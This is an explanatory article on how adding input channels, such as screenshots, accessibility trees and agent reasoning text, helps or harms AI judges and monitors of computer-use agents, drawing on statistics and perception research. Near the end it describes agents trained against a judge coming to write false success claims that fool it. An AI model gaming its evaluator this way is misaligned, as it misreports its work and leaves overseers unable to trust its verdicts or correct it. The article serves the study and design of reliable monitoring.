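# When extra input channels degrade judgment in multimodal AI monitors and evaluators

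## What AI judges and monitors see, and how the value of a channel is measured

Computer-use agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through ordinary software. They look at a web page or phone screen, click or type, check the result, and repeat until the task seems done. People rarely watch every step, so a second AI model often reads the record of the run and evaluates it. This second model is called a *judge* if it decides whether the agent completed its task, and a *monitor* if it looks for harmful or unauthorised actions.

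The record has several parts, such as screenshots, a text outline of the page, a list of actions and the agent's written reasoning. Each part that the judge or monitor receives is an input *channel*, and developers have to choose which ones to include. Researchers have found that some judges did worse with an extra channel than without it, even though extra evidence cannot make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. Interpreting these findings requires being clear about what each channel contains and what "worse" means.

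### One run, five channels

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for the night of 30 March. The agent opens the hotel's calendar but clicks the adjacent cell, 31 March, by mistake. It then presses "Reserve", pays, and reports success.

The full record of a run is its *trajectory*. In the definition that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, give, it alternates observations of the page with the agent's reasoning and action at each step. With the agent's closing message to the user, the hotel run yields five channels:

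| Channel | What it holds about the date | Verdict it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | An image of the calendar with 31 highlighted | Failure, if the image is sharp enough to read |
| Accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements, made for assistive software) | An entry for 31 March that carries the mark "selected" | Failure, if the site labels its calendar properly |
| Action log | "Click element 412", then "click element 530" | Neither |
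| Reasoning text | "I have selected 30 March, so I can reserve." | Success |
| Final message | "I have booked your room for 30 March." | Success |

The reasoning text and the final message agree only because the same mistake produced both, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. The screenshot and the tree come from the page itself, but they have gaps too. A screenshot covers only the visible part of a page, and a judge that receives just the last one may get a confirmation screen with a thank-you message but no date. The reasoning text could still be useful in another run, where it might explain a click whose purpose is unclear from the log.

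Judges in use differ in what they read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares its verifier with two earlier ones. The evaluator from the WebVoyager project reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the action history. WebJudge reads the full action history and a selection of screenshots, and leaves out the final answer because the agent may have made it up. On the hotel run, WebVoyager's evaluator would have to weigh the calendar image against a false message, while WebJudge could use the calendar image only if its selection step had kept it.

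The choice is harder for long workflows, where, according to *AgentHorizon* (2026), the relevant details may be spread across hundreds of screenshots and log entries. The paper distinguishes a *direct judge*, which receives a fixed version of the history in one request, from an *agentic judge*, which can use tools to look up any observation. A direct judge receives any added channel as part of its input, whereas an agentic judge may never open it.

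### Judges, monitors and the two meanings of "false positive"

A judge's positive verdict is "success", so accepting a failed run, such as the hotel run, is a false positive. A monitor's positive verdict is "flagged". A monitor that looks for stolen passwords or payments to strangers would make a false positive if it flagged the hotel run, where the agent only picked the wrong day. Leniency therefore leads to false positives in a judge but false negatives in a monitor, which is easy to miss when reading the two literatures together.

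Monitors also differ in how they turn judgments of individual steps into a verdict on the whole run. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) labels a task malicious if the monitor flags it at any point, so each additional step is another chance for a false alarm.

These errors matter because people act on the verdicts. Developers use judges to train agents, so accepting a booking for the wrong date rewards the agent for that mistake. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, trained the same phone agent with four sources of reward. On a set of easy tasks, the agent reached a 54.6% success rate with a rule-based checker and 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9% with three AI judges. The two lowest figures came from judges that were equally accurate (88.8%), but one was too strict and the other too lenient. The agent trained with the lenient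 judge did worse, but the two agents tied on the full task set at the end of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Judges also score agents, and in the same study the choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places in a ranking. Some verdicts also stop an agent mid-task. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes production coding tools in which a separate model approves or blocks an action before it runs. In these tools, a false positive blocks harmless work, and repeated false positives halt the agent until the user responds.

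### Measures from one table of counts

Suppose a judge reads 100 booking runs, of which 40 succeeded.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Agent failed | 18 | 42 | 60 |

All the common measures come from these four counts:

- **Precision** is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded: 32 / 50 = 64%.
- **Recall**, also known as the hit rate, is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts: 32 / 40 = 80%.
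- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 71%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts: 18 / 60 = 30%.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the judge's success on each kind of run. It accepts 80% of the good ones and rejects 70% of the bad ones, which gives 75%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that precision and F1 depend on how common the positive class is and on which class is called positive. If the same judge, with the same error rates, scores harder tasks on which only 10 of 100 runs succeed, it accepts 8 good runs and 27 bad ones, and its precision falls from 64% to 23%. Counting failure as the positive class on the original runs gives a precision of 84% and an F1 of 76%. Balanced accuracy is 75% in all three cases. Precision figures from two benchmarks with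 different success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

Collot and colleagues also show that when an imperfect judge compares two agents, the measured gap between their success rates equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's recall and its false positive rate. For the judge above, that difference is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so two agents that truly differ by 20 points appear to differ by 10.

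### Discrimination and readiness to say yes

A judge's verdicts can change because it gets better or worse at telling good runs from bad, which is its *discrimination*, or because it becomes more or less likely to accept runs, whether good or bad. *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model looks at the screenshot and returns the probability that an agent's proposed step is right. The system keeps the step if that probability exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system reject more steps, including good ones, but the probabilities don't change, so its discrimination stays the same.

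Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, puts a number on each. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, with *H* for the hit rate and *FA* for the false positive rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The sensitivity d′ measures how far apart good and bad cases lie for the judge. The criterion c measures the judge's threshold for answering yes, and a negative c means it leans towards yes. For the judge in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16.

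Dong and colleagues show that two models with similar scores can make opposite errors. On a test of whether a model should call a software tool, the two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

d′ and c often change at the same time. When Rosset and colleagues put a newer model inside WebVoyager's evaluator, its false positive rate on 140 runs fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but the share of good runs it rejected rose from 0.24 to 0.44. By the formulas above, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.4 and c from −0.3 to +0.6, so the new version discriminated better but was also much stricter.

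The formulas assume that the evidence for good and bad cases has the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives the version for unequal spreads and notes that the area under the ROC curve requires no assumption about the distributions. That area is the chance that a randomly chosen good run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Computing it well requires graded scores, which many judges do not return.

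### Ablation

Researchers measure what a channel contributes by running an *ablation*, in which they remove or add one input, hold everything else fixed and compare the verdicts. Wang and colleagues did this with 931 human-labelled phone-agent runs. Their judge received three screenshots from each run, with or without the tree and the reasoning text.

| Input | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini |
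|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| Screenshots + tree | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Screenshots + reasoning | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| Screenshots + both | 84.3% | 90.1% |

For GPT-5-mini, adding the tree to screenshots alone lowered performance by 0.4 points, while adding it to screenshots and reasoning raised performance by 1.2 points. A channel's value depends on the model and the other channels present, and an ablation measures that value for only one combination.

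The 0.4-point loss also amounts to about four runs out of 931, too few to support a conclusion. When Rosset and colleagues reran their verifier, its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 even with identical prompts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Extra input can also harm judgment by displacing other information. Wang and colleagues held the total number of pixels constant and varied how many screenshots shared them. Twelve screenshots at a quarter of full resolution gave accuracies of 86.7% and 90.3% with the two models, while 192 at one sixty-fourth gave 82.5% and 86.7%. With 192 screenshots, the judge saw more moments of the run, but the text in each was less legible. Researchers can control for input length by replacing a channel with the same channel from an unrelated run, which keeps the input's size and format but removes its relevance. If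 the judge does just as well with screenshots from an unrelated run, it was not using the original ones.

### Three meanings of "hurts"

Claims that an added channel "hurts" a judge conflate at least three different findings. The invented results below, for the same 100 runs, show how the findings differ.

| Input | Good runs accepted (of 40) | Bad runs accepted (of 60) | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
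|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, the best single channel | 32 | 18 | 64% | 80% | 75% | 1.37 |
| Screenshots + tree | 36 | 24 | 60% | 90% | 75% | 1.53 |
| Screenshots + reasoning | 36 | 28 | 56% | 90% | 72% | 1.37 |
| All five channels | 32 | 24 | 57% | 80% | 70% | 1.09 |

**The full input does worse than the best single channel.** With all five channels, the judge accepts as many good runs as it does with screenshots alone, but it also accepts six more bad ones. It has become worse at distinguishing good runs from bad, and changing the threshold will not fix that. The comparison does not show which channel is responsible. It also slightly overstates the best single channel's advantage, because a result chosen as the best of several after the fact is likely to be partly due to luck.

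**An added channel lowers one measure and raises another.** Adding the tree lowers precision by four points and raises recall by ten. Lù and colleagues report a similar trade-off in a real judge. Whether the change is harmful depends on what the judge is used for. Someone who filters training data may care most about precision. For ranking agents, however, Wang and colleagues found that a judge's precision had no correlation with how faithful its rankings were, while its F1 had a correlation of 0.90.

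**An added channel changes how readily the judge accepts a run, but not how well it distinguishes successful runs from failed ones.** With the reasoning text, the judge accepts more of both. Balanced accuracy drops from 75% to 72%, but d′, which measures discrimination, is the same, so a stricter threshold would restore the old performance without removing the channel. Balanced accuracy corrects for how common success is, but not for a badly placed threshold.

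*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a shift in readiness. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The experimenters varied the attached account of the checks that the recommending assistant had supposedly made, and whether each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Here "positive" means *reject*, so a false alarm is a correct recommendation turned down. When the reviews had no labels, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came with no account, and 60% of those that came with the most elaborate one. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The models still caught 99 to 100% of the planted errors, d′ stayed between 2.3 and 2.7, and the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The added text made the models more likely to reject recommendations, whereas one might fear that a confident account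 of careful work would make them less likely to do so.

Those are pooled figures from 19 text-only tasks, and most of the shift came from three open-weight models. The results for two Claude Opus models barely changed. Labelling the reviews reduced false rejections in every model, but in the three open-weight models false rejections still rose as the account became more detailed. The hit rates are also so close to 100% that d′ depends heavily on the statistical correction for extreme rates. A modest loss of discrimination could have gone unnoticed, particularly because the review that exposed each error was always visible.

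## Theory: when an added source of evidence improves a judgment and when it worsens it

A judge that receives an extra channel can always ignore it, so in principle the channel should never make its decisions worse on average. Statisticians and philosophers have proved this for an ideal reasoner. Added evidence worsens a real judge's decisions when the judge fails to meet a condition of the proof, for example by trusting a weak source too much or counting one source twice. For several of these failures, a short calculation gives the point at which an added channel becomes harmful.

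### Free evidence and the ideal reasoner

The ideal reasoner in these proofs is a Bayesian. It assigns a probability to each hypothesis, revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, or average payoff.

The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defined source A as more informative than source B if, for every possible decision, someone with A can achieve any level of risk achievable with B. Screenshots plus the accessibility tree are more informative than screenshots alone, because a judge with both can ignore the tree. For problems with only two hypotheses, such as success and failure, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, expressed the comparison in terms of the two kinds of error, so that at any false positive rate, the more informative source allows a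 hit rate at least as high.

I. J. Good gave a short proof that free evidence cannot lower expected utility in a three-page note of 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had all reached similar results earlier, as Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts. Suppose that a judge has to choose an action *a*, and that an observation could come out in several ways, E₁, E₂ and so on. Good's result is the inequality

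Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(a | Eₖ)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then picking the best action given the observation. The right side is the expected utility of picking one action without looking. The left side cannot be smaller, because a judge that looks can still pick that same action every time. The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every observation.

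In a hypothetical example, a judge reviews 100 booking runs, 40 of which succeeded, and gets one point for each correct verdict. With no evidence about individual runs, its best policy is to reject them all, which scores 60. The judge then also sees the agent's closing message, which sounds confident in 20 of the 40 successes and 24 of the 60 failures. After a confident message, the probability of success is 20/44, or 45%, so an ideal judge still rejects every run and scores 60. A judge that accepts a run whenever the message sounds confident gets 20 successes and 36 failures right, for a score of 56. It loses four points because it treats a slightly informative message as strong enough evidence to accept a run.

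The proof requires the judge to know how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and to act on the result. The observation must also be free. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that "free" rules out costs in time and opportunity as well as money, and that observing must not affect the events the payoff depends on.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only the average. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a free racing tip, which is worth hearing even though it might be wrong. Similarly, an agent's false report could lead an ideal judge to accept a failed run that it would otherwise reject. A single run like this is not evidence that the channel does harm.

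In most of the counterexamples philosophers have found to Good's theorem, making the observation changes the situation. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first find out who the novel's villain is. Finding out would spoil the novel, so the reader does better not to look.

Ahmed and Salow's own case is closer to a blurred screenshot. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step. A bet that pays a dollar if the position is even costs 60 cents, and so does a similar bet on odd. Without looking, neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so an observer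 who glances always loses 60 cents.

The example depends on a contested account of what the observer learns, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge. It also needs a question whose answer changes from one position to the next, and an observer who considers the three candidate positions equally likely. If the observer gave the central position a probability of 80%, looking would help. Still, a judge that has to tell 30 March from 31 March in a low-resolution image faces this type of question.

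### Drawing too strong a conclusion

A judge may read a channel correctly and still change its beliefs too much. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example that can be applied to a judge deciding whether to accept a run. Half of all runs are good. Accepting a good run gains 20, accepting a bad one loses 30, and rejecting a run gains nothing, so accepting is worthwhile only if the probability that the run is good is above 60%. A signal either proves that the run is bad or raises the probability that it is good to 9/16, about 56%. The ideal judge rejects the run in both cases and gains zero, the same as without the signal.

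Now suppose that the judge overreacts and takes the favourable signal to mean a 62.5% probability. It accepts, and loses 1.875 on average each time. The favourable signal turns up in eight runs out of nine, so the average loss over all runs is about 1.67, and the judge would do better with no signal.

A judge that underreacts, by stopping partway between its starting belief and the correct one, is never worse off with a signal than with none, but it can be worse off with a more detailed signal than with a less detailed one. In Whitmeyer's example, the judge always moves half as far as it should. With the less detailed signal, the correct probability is either 0 or 3/4. The more detailed signal splits the 3/4 cases into 5/8 and 7/8. Accepting is the right choice at all three of these favourable values, but when the correct probability is 5/8, the judge moves only from 1/2 to 9/16 and rejects.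 Its average payoff is 5 with the less detailed signal and 4.58 with the more detailed one.

Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct belief in some fixed way, only Bayes' rule guarantees both that more information never hurts and that it always helps in some decision. When there are just two hypotheses, as for a judge, some rules that avoid extreme beliefs also guarantee that more information never hurts, but they leave some of it unused. For any other fixed distortion, there is a decision in which the judge would do better with less information.

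### How much weight a weaker cue should get

How much to trust an added channel is easiest to calculate when the judgment is a number. Suppose an agent had to set a price slider on a shopping site, and the judge estimates the slider's position from two images. The sharp image gives an estimate x₁ whose errors have a standard deviation σ₁ of 1 dollar. The blurred image gives an estimate x₂ whose errors have a standard deviation σ₂ of 3 dollars. Both estimates are right on average (unbiased), and their errors are unrelated (independent).

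The judge gives weight *w* to the blurred image and 1 − *w* to the sharp one. Its combined estimate is then (1 − w)x₁ + wx₂, and the variance of that estimate is

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight and the variance that it achieves:

w* = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

V(w*) = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

This is the same as weighting each cue in proportion to its reliability, 1/σ², which is how Ghosh and Butler (2026) state the rule in their review of research on the senses, *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*. Ernst and Banks (2002) found in an experiment that people come close to this rule. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) compares language models with both this rule and a plain average.

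For the slider, the best weight on the blurred image is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, which reduces the variance only from 1 to 0.9. With equal weights, the variance rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5, so the judge would do much better with the sharp image alone.

The point at which the added cue starts to do harm follows from setting V(w) below σ₁². This simplifies to

w < 2σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = 2w*

**An added cue helps only while its weight is below twice the optimum.** For the slider, the optimal weight is 0.1, so the limit is 0.2. This margin is small in absolute terms because the cue is nearly useless, and a judge who gives it 0.1 too much weight only breaks even. A plain average, which gives each cue a weight of 0.5, helps only if the weaker cue's standard deviation is less than √3 (about 1.7) times the stronger one's.

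Bias makes the limit stricter. If the blurred image is off by a constant amount *b* that the judge does not know about, its mean squared error is σ₂² + b², and this sum takes the place of σ₂² in the formula:

w < 2σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + b²)

With a bias of 3 dollars, the limit on the cue's weight drops from 0.2 to 2/19, or about 0.105. A weight of 0.1, which was ideal without bias, now reduces the error only from 1 to 0.99. With a bias of 4 dollars, the limit is 0.077, and the same weight raises the error to 1.06. The harm comes from a wrong model of the cue, since a judge that knew the bias could subtract it and do as well as with an unbiased cue.

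### Errors that two channels share

The two images of the slider might come from the same page, and the page itself might have drawn the slider in the wrong place. Both estimates would then be wrong in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance gains a third term:

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The effect of giving the weaker cue a very small weight depends on the slope of this curve at w = 0, which is 2σ₁(ρσ₂ − σ₁). The slope is positive when

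ρ > σ₁ / σ₂

The curve is a parabola that opens upwards, so if it rises at first, it keeps rising. **If the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, any positive weight on the weaker cue worsens the judgment.** For the slider, the ratio is 1/3.

This threshold is not especially high. *Combining Forecasts* (2020), a review of research on averaging predictions, notes that forecast errors are "almost always positively correlated and often highly so". There is at least as much reason to expect channels from a single run to share errors, since they may all depend on one page or one misreading by the agent.

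The table shows the mean squared error of the combined estimate for the slider under three conditions. With the sharp image alone, the error is 1.

| Weight on the blurred image | Independent, unbiased | Bias of 3 dollars | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 4.75 | 3.25 |

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because an ideal judge that knows the correlation can still benefit from the second image. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the blurred image is about −0.07, which lowers the variance to 0.96. The weight is negative because the blurred image magnifies the shared error. If the blurred image puts the slider far above its position in the sharp image, the sharp image is probably a little too high as well, and the judge should correct downwards. A judge that treats agreement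 between the images as confirmation will instead move its estimate the wrong way.

Shared error also makes a judge overconfident. When *n* equally good channels, each with variance σ², have a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With five channels and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.6σ². A judge that assumes the channels are independent would calculate 0.2σ², a third of the true figure. Adding more channels with the same correlation cannot reduce the variance below 0.5σ².

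### Counting one source twice

The judge of the hotel booking has to choose between two hypotheses, so it is easier to work with odds. Under Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies its prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first. The calendar screenshot is four times as likely if the run failed as if it succeeded, so it favours failure by 4 to 1. The agent writes "I have selected 30 March" in 90% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, so this claim favours success by 3 to 1. The combined odds of failure are 4 to 3, a probability of 57%, and the judge correctly rejects the run.

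Now suppose the action log includes the agent's own description of each step, and the software copies the claim into the log. The entry adds no new fact about the booking, but a judge that treats it as new evidence divides the odds of failure by 3 again. The odds fall to 4/9, a probability of 31%, and the judge accepts the run.

The judge should ask how likely the log entry is *given that the agent has already made the claim*. The software copies the claim in successful and failed runs alike, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of failure stay at 4/3. A repetition that involves some fresh checking deserves more weight. If the agent rechecks the page before writing its final message and catches the mistake in 20% of failed runs, the message repeats the claim in 100% of successful runs and 80% of failed ones. The repeated claim then favours success by only 1.25 to 1, which lowers the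 odds of failure to about 1.07, and the judge still leans towards rejecting.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, use this form to model how AI systems combine a text and an image:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + β₁ × (text evidence) + β₂ × (image evidence)

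If text and image are independent given the answer, a calibrated observer gives each a weight of 1. Counting a claim twice is the same as giving it a weight of 2. In the hotel example, the claim contributes ln 3 = 1.10 towards success and the screenshot ln 4 = 1.39 towards failure, so the verdict flips to success once the weight on the claim exceeds 1.26. A judge that gives the agent's prose a little too much weight could make the same mistake even if the record contains no duplicate.

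### Yes-or-no decisions

The same trade-off appears in d′, the measure of how well a judge separates good runs from bad ones. Suppose that the judge derives a score from each channel, scaled so that scores within each group of runs have a standard deviation of 1. On the first channel, good runs score d₁ higher than bad runs on average, and on the second they score d₂ higher. If the errors are independent and the judge simply adds the scores, the gap between good and bad runs becomes d₁ + d₂ while the standard deviation grows to √2. Its discrimination is therefore

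d′ = (d₁ + d₂) / √2

Adding a channel with no information to one with a d′ of 2 lowers d′ to 2/√2 = 1.41. The area under the ROC curve, Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, falls from about 0.92 to 0.84, and balanced accuracy at the best threshold falls from 84% to 76%. Adding four such channels lowers d′ to 2/√5 = 0.89 and the area to 0.74.

For the sum to beat the first channel alone, d₂ has to exceed (√2 − 1)d₁. **With equal weights, an added channel must have at least 0.41 of the better channel's d′ to help.** If the judge instead weights each score in proportion to its d′, it achieves

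d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

which is never lower than d₁.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) derived the same two formulas in *Optimally interacting minds*, for two people who decide together which of two displays contained a faint target. They measured sensitivity by the slope of each person's response curve instead of d′, but the algebra is identical. The formula with the 0.41 limit applies when the two people share only their confidence, and the formula that guarantees no loss applies when they share both the signal each received and how noisy it was. The pairs they tested followed the confidence formula. When the weaker member had less than 0.4 of the stronger member's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the stronger member alone.

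In any system where separate models score separate channels and a final step adds up the scores, the total could be worse than the best single score even if each model reports its confidence accurately. The final step also has to account for how informative each channel is.

### Evidence about a different event

All the formulas so far assume that the two cues concern the same thing. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter who hears a bird in a tree and sees a branch move. Using the branch's movement to locate the bird improves the hunter's aim if the bird moved the branch, but worsens it if the wind did.

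Agent records contain many pairs of items that are both accurate but disagree, because a page changes between one step and the next. For example, a log line from before the agent corrected a form can disagree with a screenshot taken afterwards. A judge that assumes both describe the same state has to conclude that one of them is wrong.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, set out a model for this problem and found that it fitted people's judgments of where sights and sounds came from. The observer first works out how likely it is that the cues have a common cause. Write C = 1 for a common cause, C = 2 for separate causes and *p* for the prior probability of a common cause. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability *q* is

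q = P(x₁, x₂ | C = 1)p / [P(x₁, x₂ | C = 1)p + P(x₁, x₂ | C = 2)(1 − p)]

The observer then calculates one estimate on each assumption and averages them:

estimate = q × (estimate from both cues) + (1 − q) × (estimate from the relevant cue alone)

This average is the best estimate when the aim is to minimise squared error. For yes-or-no questions the same averaging applies to probabilities.

Suppose the last screenshot before payment shows 31 March as the selected date, while a log line gives 30 March, the date the user asked for. The two dates are equally likely beforehand. The judge reads such screenshots correctly 90% of the time, and 95% of log lines correctly give the date selected when the software wrote them. The judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the screenshot and log line come from the same moment.

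If the screenshot and the log disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the log is more reliable. The chance that the screenshot is right and the log wrong is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The probability that the screenshot's date is correct is therefore 0.045/0.14, or 32%. A judge that always combined the two would accept the booking.

But the disagreement is itself evidence that the moments differ. Two records of one moment disagree 14% of the time, and records of unrelated moments disagree half the time. The probability of a common moment falls from 80% to

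q = 0.8 × 0.14 / (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.53

If the log line describes an earlier moment, it is not evidence about the final date, and the screenshot has a 90% chance of being right. Averaged over both cases, the judge's probability that the agent booked 31 March is now 0.53 × 0.32 + 0.47 × 0.90 = 0.59, so it rejects the run.

The answer depends heavily on *p*. If timestamps made it 99% likely that the two cues came from the same moment, the probability of 31 March would be 34% and the judge would accept. Körding and colleagues held *p* fixed in their experiment but note that outside the laboratory it varies with context and with the delay between the cues. A judge that receives screenshots and log lines without timestamps or step numbers has little basis for estimating *p*.

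For numerical cues with normally distributed errors, a large gap between them counts against a common cause. If the possible positions are widely spread, the likelihood of a gap under a common cause is proportional to

exp[−(x₁ − x₂)² / 2(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

With the slider's standard deviations of 1 and 3 dollars, a gap of 3 dollars is 64% as likely as no gap, and a gap of 10 dollars is less than 1% as likely. As the gap grows, the weaker cue therefore shifts the estimate more at first and then less, until it has almost no effect, a pattern that no fixed weight can reproduce.

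Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization*, built the model into a system that locates sounds with microphones and a camera. They compared four policies on events where the camera had found at least one object that could have made the sound. The figures are average direction errors in degrees.

| Policy | All events | Source on screen | Source off screen |
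|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 30.41 | 28.15 | 30.95 |
| Always combine with the nearest matching object | 61.47 | 12.74 | 89.20 |
| Combine if the two lie within 20° of each other | 29.64 | 26.21 | 31.03 |
| Causal inference | 29.50 | 25.40 | 31.20 |

Always combining sight and sound more than halved the error when the source was visible and nearly tripled it when it was not. About two-thirds of the sources were off screen, so the overall error doubled. By these figures, roughly four in five sources would have to be visible for always combining to reduce the overall error. The causal model avoided almost all of the added error on off-screen sources, but it improved estimates for visible sources by only 2.75 degrees out of a possible 15.41. The simple 20-degree cut-off did nearly as well as the causal model. In this test, most of the benefit came from having some check on whether the sight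 and the sound belonged together.

### Limited attention and text written by the agent

The formulas treat each channel's reliability as fixed, but in practice adding one channel can make a judge worse at reading another. In the slider example, suppose adding the blurred image raises the variance of the judge's reading of the sharp image from 1 to *k*. Even with the best weights, the combined variance is 9k/(9 + k), which is below 1 only if *k* is below 1.125. **The judge is therefore better off without the blurred image if adding it raises the variance of the sharp image's reading by more than 12.5%.** The screenshot experiment by Wang and colleagues involved this kind of trade-off, since more images under a fixed pixel budget meant less legible text in each. Good's theorem does not apply in such a case because adding the new observation makes the judge worse at reading the existing ones.

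A heavy load may also affect how far a judge updates its beliefs. Whitmeyer cites work by Ba and colleagues (2024) in which cognitive limits lead to underreaction to evidence in simple settings and overreaction in complex ones. AI judges may not follow the same pattern, but overreaction, unlike underreaction, can make a signal worse than no signal.

A different problem arises when the agent being judged writes the channel's content. The claim "I have selected 30 March" favoured success by 3 to 1 only because agents wrote it in 90% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones. If developers train an agent against a judge that rewards this sentence, the agent may come to write it in 90% of failed runs too. The claim is then worthless as evidence, but a judge that still uses the old ratio will divide the odds of failure by 3. With a screenshot that favours failure by 2 to 1, it arrives at odds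 of failure of 2/3 and accepts a run that it should have rejected. If the sentence became more common in failed runs than in successful ones, it would be evidence of failure, but the judge would still count it as evidence of success.

Discounting such a channel offers some protection. Whitmeyer mentions a related result, from work with von Beringe, that a malevolent party can always exploit someone who overreacts to information and can never exploit someone who underreacts. But underreacting here means moving only part of the way to the correct Bayesian belief. A judge that relies on an outdated ratio is moving towards the wrong belief, and going only halfway may still leave it worse off than if it had never read the claim.

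Reading an agent's reasoning text may also change that text, because an agent that has been rewarded or penalised for it may write it differently. This breaks the condition that observing something must not change it. An ablation on old runs measures how much the reasoning text helped the judge on those runs, and the result may not hold for agents trained with a judge that reads their reasoning.

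## Experiments on people given conflicting senses or extra information

In tests of perception, such as judging an object's height by sight and touch, people weight each sense roughly by its reliability and usually do better with two senses than with one. But an extra source of evidence often adds little in tests of judgment, such as spotting a lie or predicting a student's grades, and it sometimes makes people less accurate.

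### From one dominant sense to graded weighting

In 1964 Irvin Rock and Jack Victor had people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle. As Ernst and Banks (2002) recount, vision determined the perceived shape almost completely. Researchers called the effect *visual capture* and later found it in judgments of size, depth and location. Ventriloquism relies on it too, because an audience that sees a puppet's mouth move hears the voice as coming from the puppet.

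Other experiments found that vision does not always dominate. When people judge how rough a surface is, touch and vision count about equally. Klein (1966) and McDonnell and Duffett (1972) found that touch dominated judgments of size when people gave their answers by touch. Heller blurred people's view of an object with stained glass, and *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* reports that this reduced the contribution of vision.

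Heller's result suggests that a sense's influence depends on how good its information is at the time. To test this, researchers must measure each sense's reliability on its own, then check whether those measurements predict how people judge when they use both.

### Judging height by sight and touch

Ernst and Banks presented observers with two raised ridges, one after the other, and asked which was taller. Observers saw the ridges as a three-dimensional computer image in a mirror. Motorised devices behind the mirror pushed against the thumb and index finger to simulate the feel of a ridge, so the experimenters could set the seen height and the felt height separately.

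The observers first did the task with one sense at a time. Ernst and Banks recorded how much taller than a 55 mm standard a ridge had to be for observers to call it taller 84% of the time. This threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the observer's estimates, so a low threshold means a reliable sense. It was about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch and about 4% by sight with a clean image. The experimenters then added noise to the image by shifting its dots randomly in depth, and the visual threshold rose to 20% at the highest of four noise levels.

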